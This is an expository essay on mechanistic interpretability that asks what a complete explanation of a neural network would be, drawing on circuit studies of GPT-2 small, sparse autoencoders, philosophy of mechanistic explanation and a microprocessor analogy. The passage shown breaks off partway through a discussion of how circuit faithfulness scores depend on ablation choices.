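# What would count as a finished explanation in mechanistic interpretability, and whether one can be had

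## Neural networks and the attempt to explain their inner workings

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the calculations inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the work as reverse engineering a network's mechanisms "into human-understandable algorithms and concepts". The motive is partly practical, because developers want to monitor, predict and correct systems that they rely on but do not understand. It is also scientific, because a network that can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which no human can do, may contain knowledge worth extracting. Researchers in the field share most of a vocabulary and many methods, but they do not agree on what result would let them call a line of research finished.

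### A small language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. One example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards. It takes a piece of text and gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on unfinished sentences of one pattern, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a reader would complete with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged 49%.

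A model's weights are its adjustable numbers. They stay the same whatever text goes in, and together they determine what the model computes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing a particular text, so they change with every input.

The calculation runs through a series of stages, or layers, of which GPT-2 small has twelve. Each position in the text has its own list of activations, which begins as a numerical code for the word at that position. Every layer then adds something to the list:

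activations after the layer = activations before it + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns shares of attention, which add up to one, to that position and every earlier one. It then brings over a transformed version of the information there, in proportion to those shares. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. Wang and colleagues found a few heads that, at the end of the Mary-and-John sentences, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name and copy it towards the output. Each neuron works on one position at a time. It multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position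 into a score for every word, and the scores into probabilities.

Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a single word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 49% gives a loss of about 0.71, a probability of 99% a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 1% a loss of 4.6. Training starts with random weights, computes the loss on some text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a vast number of times. The model's ability to pick "Mary" comes from these repeated small shifts, not from a rule about names that someone wrote.

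### Why its designers do not know the algorithm

In this sense, engineers build a network without knowing how it works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

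Good test results do not show how a network reaches its answers, or everything it can do. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the internals of language models, notes that creators and users routinely discover new capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a large model has finished training.

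Yet anyone with a network's weights file can print every weight and record every activation. A weight describes how strongly one activation affects a later one, though, so it means nothing until somebody knows what those two activations stand for. In a 2022 note, Chris Olah, a founder of the field, compares this to the line of code y = x + 5, which is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are (Olah, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*).

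Testing a language model on every possible input is not a practical substitute for studying its inner workings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 possible ten-word texts, and each further word multiplies that number by 50,000. The model's weights are a finite and far shorter description of the same behaviour. Olah bases the case for looking inside on this difference, provided that someone can understand the description.

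### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Understanding a neural network requires units larger or more meaningful than single numbers. The basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses in its computation. For example, in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers studied in detail, certain neurons respond to curved lines, each to curves at a particular angle.

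Explaining a neural network would mostly take patience if every neuron stood for one feature, but many stand for several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing relevant in common. These "polysemantic" neurons make the weights hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections between features, which nobody can consider separately.

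The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, for example high in one, slightly positive in another and negative in a third. In InceptionV1, the classic example, one layer has a neuron for cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. An n-dimensional space holds only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and features stored along the latter interfere with one another somewhat. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

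A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. If h is the list, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a direction in the dictionary and nearly all the strengths z are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a constant times the sum of the strengths, and that penalty keeps most of them at zero. For a layer with 1,000 activations per word, for example, a typical autoencoder might learn 8,000 directions and use 32 of them for any one word. Researchers, or a language model that assists them, then look at the texts on which a direction is most active and give it a name. On large models the method has yielded millions of candidate features, many of them easier to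 interpret than neurons, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or play no causal part.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In one small circuit in InceptionV1, wheel features excite the car neuron from the lower part of its field of view and car-window features excite it from the upper part. Researchers describe circuits in terms of different parts. The parts of the car circuit are features, whereas the circuit that Wang and colleagues published for the Mary-and-John task consists of 26 attention heads, which they acknowledge is a coarser division.

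Researchers test whether a part matters by ablation, which means replacing its output with an uninformative value and seeing what changes. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its usual level. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar of the sentence, so a fall in the model's preference for "Mary" is evidence that the head helps to identify her.

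### The founding claims of 2020

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead proposed tracing individual neurons and their connections, even if it took thousands of hours, to do for neural networks what the microscope had done for biology.

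They made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. The third, which they named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called all three claims speculative, and noted that of the three claims with which Theodor Schwann launched cell theory in 1839, two survived and one proved badly wrong.

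The best evidence concerned the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible, and got curves. The photographs that excite it most also contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They then worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, and wrote a set of weights by hand that used the same method and behaved much like the original. This is a demanding standard, which they largely met for one family of neurons. But they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and could not rule out that something other than curves occasionally excites the neurons.

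There was much less evidence for universality. Curve detectors had appeared in four well-known image networks, but Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. Six years later, Barez and colleagues found reasonable support for a weak version, that different networks arrive at similar algorithms, and much less for the strong version, that their internal representations also converge.

One remark in the essay matters more to the question of an endpoint than its three claims do. Olah and colleagues conceded that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour, but thought that with enough effort researchers could break the broad statements down into narrow ones. If so, researchers could explain the whole network by combining explanations of its circuits. Olah and colleagues did not show this, and wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of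 understanding a single vision model".

### The comparison with decompiling a program

An analogy with software has done the most to shape expectations about explaining neural networks. A programmer writes source code, with named variables and comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that the processor executes. *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, a study of how to predict variable names in decompiled programs, explains that the compiler discards names, comments and the structure of loops because the processor doesn't need them. An analyst who has only the binary must work out whether the variable a decompiler labels "v1" is a length, an index or a count.

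Olah compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program is running. A neuron, or a direction across neurons, corresponds to a variable. In this analogy, the central task is to divide the activations into parts with separate meanings, as an analyst divides memory into variables, because the weights become readable only after that. Listing the raw instructions is the easy step in both fields, and *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of notes on the parallel, makes the same point about binaries.

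Compiled operating systems are enormous, yet analysts often manage to understand such programs eventually. This answers the common objection that neural networks are simply too big to understand. The comparison also suggests that the work will be slow and the explanations long. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no standard recipe.

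The comparison with reverse engineering a compiled program is misleading about what would count as a finished explanation. An analyst can hope to recover something close to the source code that a person wrote for the program, but no such code ever existed for a neural network. The network's variables may not match concepts that people have words for, and Olah admits that even "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Defining a feature as a property that a human can articulate leaves out whatever humans fail to understand. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided, which avoids that problem but is vaguer.

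### A promise without a finishing line

Early work in the field aimed to reverse engineer networks but did not specify what would count as finished, and later definitions have not done so either. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) distinguishes two uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In one, researchers try to recover the full algorithm that a network has learned, which they have mostly attempted in toy models trained on tasks such as modular addition. In the other, they explain a single aspect of a model's behaviour, for example by identifying a circuit. A circuit can therefore succeed by the second standard while explaining only a small part of the network's algorithm.

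Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting a large model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs might require knowing nearly everything about it, while a practical goal might require only one well-chosen direction in one layer. Researchers who accept this definition can therefore disagree about whether a given piece of work is nearly complete or has barely begun.

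Researchers now propose four different endpoints for mechanistic interpretability. The first is a complete circuit description, which accounts for the network's computation part by part. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full mechanistic understanding, to be reached by testing circuits ever more strictly. The second is a compressed theory, much shorter than the network but still accurate about it. Jason Gross and colleagues pursue this through mathematical proofs about a model's performance, which become shorter as understanding improves. The third is a set of predictive laws. Simon and colleagues hope to develop these as "learning mechanics", a physics-like theory of how networks train and what they come to represent. The fourth is only as much understanding as a chosen task needs. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this position, which put them in disagreement with advocates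 of full understanding in December 2025.

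## What a complete account could mean

In one sense, the weights of GPT-2 small and the code that runs it are a complete account of the model, because together they determine the probability it gives to every possible next word after any text. But nobody in the field counts them as an explanation, so researchers kept studying the model after OpenAI released it.

One way to describe what is missing is to link understanding with compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the view that a person understands a series of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the series or predict how it continues. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can replace a long table of a swinging pendulum's positions over an hour. A network's weights pass this test in part, since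 they are far shorter than a list of the model's answers to every text. But a zip file is also shorter than the document inside it, and it is hardly easier to understand. The shorter description must also let a person see why the model gives the answers it does.

In a 1982 book, the vision scientist David Marr argued that a machine that processes information can be studied at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds because a bill should come to the same total in whatever order the goods are rung up. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the data and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that perform the procedure, such as gears or transistors.

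For a neural network, the implementation level consists of multiplications by the weights and the hardware that performs them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers formally know essentially everything about this level. The gaps in their knowledge are at the other two levels. Olah's comparison of the weights to a compiled binary implies the same, because a binary contains every instruction but doesn't explain what the instructions mean. Researchers can measure every quantity in the network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part at will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of a body. Researchers still have to find out by experiment how the whole network works.

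### Scope, precision, level and audience

Marr's levels show what kind of thing the weights file lacks, but not how much of it a researcher must supply to finish the explanation. For example, Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John sentences from the previous section has something at each level. The problem is to name the person who receives the drink. The procedure is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that remains. The implementation is a circuit of 26 attention heads. Whether this account is complete depends on four things that the word "complete" leaves open.

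Scope is the range of behaviour and inputs that the account covers. Wang and colleagues studied sentences of a single pattern. A researcher could extend the scope to every text in which the model has to choose between names, or to everything those 26 heads do on any text. The claim that a certain head copies names may be true for the original sentences but false or incomplete for computer code. Even an account of the entire network on all inputs would not cover all of a chatbot, which also includes a rule for picking words from the network's probabilities and often instructions, tools and other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explanations of the network alone may reveal little about such a system when the relation between the two is complicated.

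Precision is how closely the account has to agree with the network. The three-step procedure predicts that "Mary" will always be more likely than "John". This is wrong for about 700 of the 100,000 sentences, and the procedure doesn't explain the exceptions. It is much worse at predicting probabilities. Anyone who followed it would name Mary with certainty, whereas GPT-2 small gives roughly half of the probability to other words, and the procedure doesn't explain why.

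An account also has a level of description. This choice is finer than Marr's, because researchers can describe the implementation itself in terms of single weights, neurons, heads or whole layers. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that an explanation can be complete at one of these levels while ignoring details at the others. Their example is work on how language models retrieve facts, which describes the operations of large sub-modules without mentioning neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that no level is more mechanistic than the others. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. In their view, the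 right level depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to change which name GPT-2 small produces needs to know which heads are involved, while someone who only wants to predict its answer to a new sentence may get further with the three-step procedure.

An explanation has to be understood by somebody, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best one depends on the concepts and expectations its reader starts with. Any reader of English can follow the three-step procedure, but the account of the heads takes some knowledge of how transformers work. An account of the same behaviour in terms of thousands of small features might be usable by a team with a year to work on it, or only by another AI system that can keep track of all of them at once. The last case is awkward because an AI that understood a network completely could perhaps monitor it reliably while the people in charge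 learned nothing about it. "The principle of explanatory optimism" is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the hope that people could, with time and good aids, understand everything important in such networks, but they offer no proof of it.

Here, a complete account means an explanation that leaves out nothing relevant for a stated scope, precision and audience. The right level of description is whichever one lets that audience reach that precision over that scope, so it can vary.

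### How precise an explanation has to be

Researchers usually state the scope of their work, at least roughly, but often leave its precision unstated. *Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Vaintrob admits that this is a little banal, and supports it by showing that interpretation at either extreme of precision would be absurd.

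The n-gram model is at the coarse end. It is a table that predicts the next word from the two or three words before it, using only how often each sequence occurs. Vaintrob notes that such a table accounts for nearly all of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. By that measure the table almost fully explains Llama, even though it predicts text worse than GPT-1, a very early and very small language model. The measure is misleading because most of what people value in a large model comes from the last small gains in loss.

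At the most detailed level, an explanation would have to reproduce every accident of the network's history. The training data include blurred photographs and mislabelled examples, and are only a finite sample of the possible data. Training starts from random weights and moves in finite steps. Even a perfectly trained network can usually only approximate its target function, as a network built from straight-line segments approximates a smooth curve. Vaintrob considers it enough to identify an idealised algorithm and show how the weights approximate it, and says we should be suspicious of an interpretation that leaves no room for imprecision.

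Vaintrob rejects the requirement that a complete explanation cover everything in a network that lowers its loss, because networks memorise. There is evidence that a network may use only a fraction of its parameters for abilities that generalise to new inputs, and it can use spare capacity to store individual training examples. Each stored example slightly lowers the training loss, so each would need explaining under that requirement. Counting only what lowers the loss on new text does not remove the difficulty. If a few dozen fans post the same line from an obscure novel, the line will probably appear in both the training and test data, and a circuit that had memorised it would be counted as general knowledge. There is a gradual range of cases between that circuit and one that handles facts about Paris, and somebody has to decide where in that range an explanation may stop.

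Vaintrob proposes making this decision visible in experiments by slightly degrading the network. A sampling procedure looks for a random set of weights near the trained ones that gives a chosen, worse loss. In theory, this tends to first remove whatever takes a lot of information to store but helps performance little, including memorised examples. The researcher then checks whether the claimed circuit still works in the degraded network, and can report the loss at which the claim holds. He suggests interpreting these losses by comparing them with those of older models. If researchers replaced a current model with their explanation of it, and the result predicted text as well as a model from a few generations earlier, they would know roughly how good the explanation was. He thought achieving this would be a massive triumph, and that nobody was near it. He also doubts whether loss is the best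 scale.

That doubt leads to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's extension of his remark, which they credit to the researcher Nora Belrose, that an interpretation is always relative to a metric as well as to a degree of precision. The metric can change which of two explanations looks better. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 50% and an explanation predicts 40%, while the model gives another word 1% and the explanation predicts 0.1%. The error in probability is ten percentage points for the first word and less than one for the second. But if each word does come next, the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by ln(0.5/0.4), about 0.22, on the first word, and by ln(0.01/0.001), about 2.3, on the second. Someone worried about rare and dangerous outputs would care far more about the second error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the choice of metric and precision depends on what the interpreter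 wants. Guarantees about a safety-critical system call for high precision, but steering a model roughly in one direction may not.

A proposal inspired by physics would put an upper limit on how precise an explanation can usefully be. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) borrow from renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to average out fine detail and work out which quantities still matter at a coarser scale. They conjecture that training gives every network a natural limit of resolution, the finest structure it has learned from its data. Researchers set the resolution of their interpretability tools. For example, a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary may replace one direction for "scientist" with separate directions for Einstein and Turing. Under this proposal, a good tool would not make finer distinctions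 than the network does, though it could stop earlier to give a simpler picture. This is still a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues do not expect one canonical scale.

### Matching the answers and matching the steps

So far, an explanation's agreement with a network has mostly meant that their outputs match. This is a weak test, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. For example, a network that computes (a + b)² might add the numbers and square the sum, or it might compute a² + 2ab + b². With a = 3 and b = 4, the first procedure produces 7 as an intermediate value and the second produces 9, 24 and 16, but both return 49. Because the two procedures agree on every input, testing outputs can't show which one the network uses.

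Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match. Let xᵢ be the network's activations at layer i, and sᵢ the activations the explanation predicts there. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a chosen set of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer. This assumes that the network contains a definite procedure for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it contains exactly one, but other researchers dispute this. The definition again depends on scope, through the choice of D, and on precision, through how closely sᵢ must match xᵢ.

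Their definition of mechanistic interpretability is stricter still about what sort of explanation qualifies. It has four conditions:

- A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, and explains why it gives the probabilities it gives. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer is an explanation of the system instead.
- An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist, as far as anyone can tell. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails, however neatly one event leads to the next.
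- A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but gives no steps.
- A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

The causal-mechanistic condition rules out more than the definition's other conditions do. It excludes correlations, such as a rise in ice-cream sales on days with shark attacks. It also excludes explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood, and explanations by general law. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" is true, but it fails the condition until someone adds that the atoms vibrate harder and move apart. One of the four endpoints that researchers now propose is a set of predictive laws about how networks learn. Such laws could be accurate and extremely useful without being a mechanistic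 explanation on this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not regard work outside their definition as useless, but a researcher who adopts the definition is committed to the view that laws alone cannot complete an explanation.

The weights file satisfies the letter of all four conditions. It concerns the model itself, gives a gapless causal chain from input to output, and contains no fictional entities, and a single wrong number in it would show up in the outputs. It also has perfect explanatory faithfulness, because its activations at every layer are the network's own. It fails a different demand, for a compressed account at Marr's upper levels that some audience can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say themselves that their conditions are only necessary, and leave for later work the question of what makes one valid explanation better than another.

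### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Philosophers of science have argued about what makes an explanation complete in biology and neuroscience, where explanation by mechanism is common. They take a mechanism to be a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. If explaining means describing the mechanism, it may seem that a fuller description always explains more, and that the ideal explanation would describe everything.

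Arnon Levy and William Bechtel objected to this emphasis on specifics in "Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms" (2013). They argued that in many mechanisms what matters is the pattern of causal connections between the parts. In their view, scientists explain how such a pattern behaves partly by leaving out what the parts are made of and treating them as points joined by arrows, as graph theory does. They illustrated this with network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks.

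Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied to this line of criticism in "Are More Details Better?" (2020), arguing that believers in mechanistic explanation don't have to want every detail. In their account, a complete explanation contains all the details relevant to the phenomenon and no others. Of two models of a mechanism, the one with more of the relevant details explains more, other things being equal. Which details are relevant depends on the question being asked, which is always why one thing happened rather than some particular alternative.

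Wang and colleagues asked why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" rather than "John". Because their ablation preserved the grammar of the sentence, a head that only helps the model predict some name or other is irrelevant to that contrast. The same head would be highly relevant to why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "the". A circuit could therefore be a complete answer to one of these questions and a very incomplete answer to the other.

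Craver and Kaplan's standard still has a problem with neural networks, because most weights make some tiny difference to most outputs. If every difference counts as relevant, the complete explanation of almost any behaviour is close to the weights file. The standard needs a threshold, which the stated precision can supply. A detail is then relevant if omitting it would push the explanation's error above the permitted level. With that threshold, the two sides are much closer than they first appear, but they still disagree about whether leaving out details improves an explanation or only helps readers with limited time and memory. If it only helps such readers, an AI without those limits should prefer the longer account. If Levy and Bechtel are right, even that AI has a reason to want the shorter one, because it shows which other networks, built from different parts, would behave in the same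 way.

An incomplete explanation can mislead people who don't notice what it leaves out. Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies treat the discovery that a component affects a behaviour as an explanation of the behaviour, without saying what operation the component performs. They cite the philosophical warning that such incomplete mechanisms produce a false sense of understanding. In their example, researchers had located the layers that carry factual information in a GPT model, which seemed to imply that editing those layers was the way to change a fact. Later experiments showed that the location of the information was a poor predictor of where an edit would succeed. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of how the model recalls a fact might have prevented the mistake.

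### A chip that people already understand

It is hard to judge whether a method leads to understanding when nobody knows what the right answer looks like, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, whose near-identical variant, the 6507, ran the Atari video game system. Others had already dissolved the casing of a chip, photographed the silicon and worked out the wiring of all 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation could run commercial games, and it gave the voltage on every wire at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

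Jonas and Kording wrote down in advance what a satisfying answer would be. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a number in one of its registers (small internal stores) or communicates with the outside. An arithmetic unit does the sums, using an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Many computer science undergraduates learn this account. Jonas and Kording use it as their standard of full understanding, even though it ignores most individual transistors.

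Jonas and Kording's analysis of a processor's wiring sorted its transistors into types by their connections. One type stored the chip's state, and another controlled traffic between certain registers and an internal data line. Jonas and Kording judged that these results, though they looked impressive, came nowhere near showing how the processor works. The results were also partly misleading, since the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

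They then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. A neuroscientist who found this in a brain might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding grossly misleading, because each of these transistors does some simple job, such as forming part of an adder, that one game needs and another does not. They also applied other standard techniques, including measures of how individual transistors respond and of activity across the whole chip. Many of the measurements resembled those from real brains, but none led to the textbook account.

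Jonas and Kording had exact data, perfect control and a full wiring diagram, but their methods still did not yield an explanation. An interpretability researcher with a weights file is in a similar position. The transistor-removal experiment was a form of ablation, and its result is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a component is "for" a behaviour. It also shows what goes wrong when an account is vague about scope and level. "This transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong" is true within the three games tested, but is unlikely to hold for a fourth. Single transistors were also the wrong level for finding the role of an adder.

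Jonas and Kording themselves give a reason why the comparison is less discouraging than it may seem. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they had been able to make the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, they could have learned much more by removing transistors. Interpretability researchers can often arrange something like this, and the Mary-and-John sentences, which vary the names and hold everything else fixed, are an attempt to do it. Researchers can also replace a part of a model with one they built themselves. This is close to a test that Jonas and Kording mention, that one understands a part of a system when one can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic component. Olah and colleagues came near to meeting that test for the curve detectors.

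The analogy also fails in a way that makes neural networks harder to explain. People designed the 6502 in terms of registers, adders and gates, so a short account at several levels already existed, and Jonas and Kording could see that their methods had missed it. Nobody has such an account of a large language model to compare results with. Jonas and Kording recommended first testing methods on complicated artificial systems whose workings people already know.

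## Complete circuit descriptions

A complete circuit description would name the parts of a neural network that produce a behaviour, state what each part computes from its inputs and show which parts pass results to which. An engineer who knows the 6502 microprocessor can describe that chip in this way. The description would also be accurate enough that someone could run it in place of the network and get the same behaviour. A description of the whole network would have to cover every behaviour. Researchers have mostly worked on one behaviour at a time, and they have found it hard to decide when a description of even one is right.

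### The Mary-and-John circuit and its three tests

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one that Wang and colleagues described for choosing "Mary" over "John" in GPT-2 small, a task they call indirect object identification. They started at the output and worked backwards. At each step they ran the model on a Mary-and-John sentence, but along one route between two parts they substituted the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that route mattered. This search produced 26 attention heads in seven classes:

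- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of its first appearance.
- Previous-token heads copy information about "John" to the position just after it.
- Induction heads use that copied information to do the same job as the duplicate-token heads by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) collect these signals at the end of the sentence and turn the next class of heads away from "John".
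- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it towards the output.
- Negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's losses when it is wrong.
- Backup name-mover heads copy the name towards the output if the name-mover heads are missing.

Wang and colleagues tested these labels separately. For example, they fed many names through the name-mover heads' weights and checked whether each name came out among the five highest-scoring words. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

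To judge the circuit as a whole, the researchers measured how well any given set of heads does the task. M is the full model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences, with every head outside C ablated. For the full model, F(M) is 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in a set K.

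- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. This is faithfulness of outputs and does not concern the internal steps.
- **Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality** asks whether the circuit contains only what the model uses: for every head v in C, there should be some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

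The second test is needed because models may contain redundant components. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them to do a task. A researcher who finds one has a perfectly faithful explanation of the output but has missed half of the mechanism. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model reveals the omission, because the explanation is then empty while the model still does the task. Redundancy also complicates the minimality test, because removing either circuit changes nothing while the other remains. To test one circuit, the researcher has to remove the other first.

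The circuit's F(C) fell short of the model's by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies. But when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the discrepancy as large as possible, they found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the whole effect the circuit was meant to explain. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

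They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its performance was within 0.1 of the model's, so a researcher who tested only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the full circuit. But the smaller circuit failed the easier completeness tests that the full circuit passed.

The circuit did allow a prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice and choosing the other, then repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on the altered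 sentences.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all the name-mover heads at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. Four of them already behaved much like name movers, while the rest behaved in more varied ways, such as attending to both names equally. They suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they did not test this.

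Later work found that this kind of compensation, now called self-repair, is common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that it occurs across the general text that models train on, even when only a single head is removed, although it is imperfect and noisy. Possibly 30% of it comes from a step that rescales the model's activations. Removing a head makes the activations smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier parts of the model contribute, and that have less to cancel when one of those parts is removed. The neurons that do this vary from one text to the next.

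Complete descriptions face a serious difficulty because researchers learn what a part does mainly by removing it, which leaves a slightly different model. If the effect is small, the part may be unimportant, or another part may have compensated for it. A list of parts that omits these backups describes the model's normal operation correctly but gives wrong predictions for some interventions. Including them means describing parts by what they would do under conditions that may never arise in use. Wang and colleagues included them, so their circuit is larger than one that only does the task.

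### What the score measures

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole parts of the model or only the connections between them, whether they replaced activations with averages or with activations from a different sentence, and whether they ablated at every word or only at certain positions.

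Miller and colleagues then re-tested the Mary-and-John circuit under several of these choices. Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores. When they also specified word positions, the version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Using activations from other sentences instead of averages gave lower scores, as did ablating at every position.

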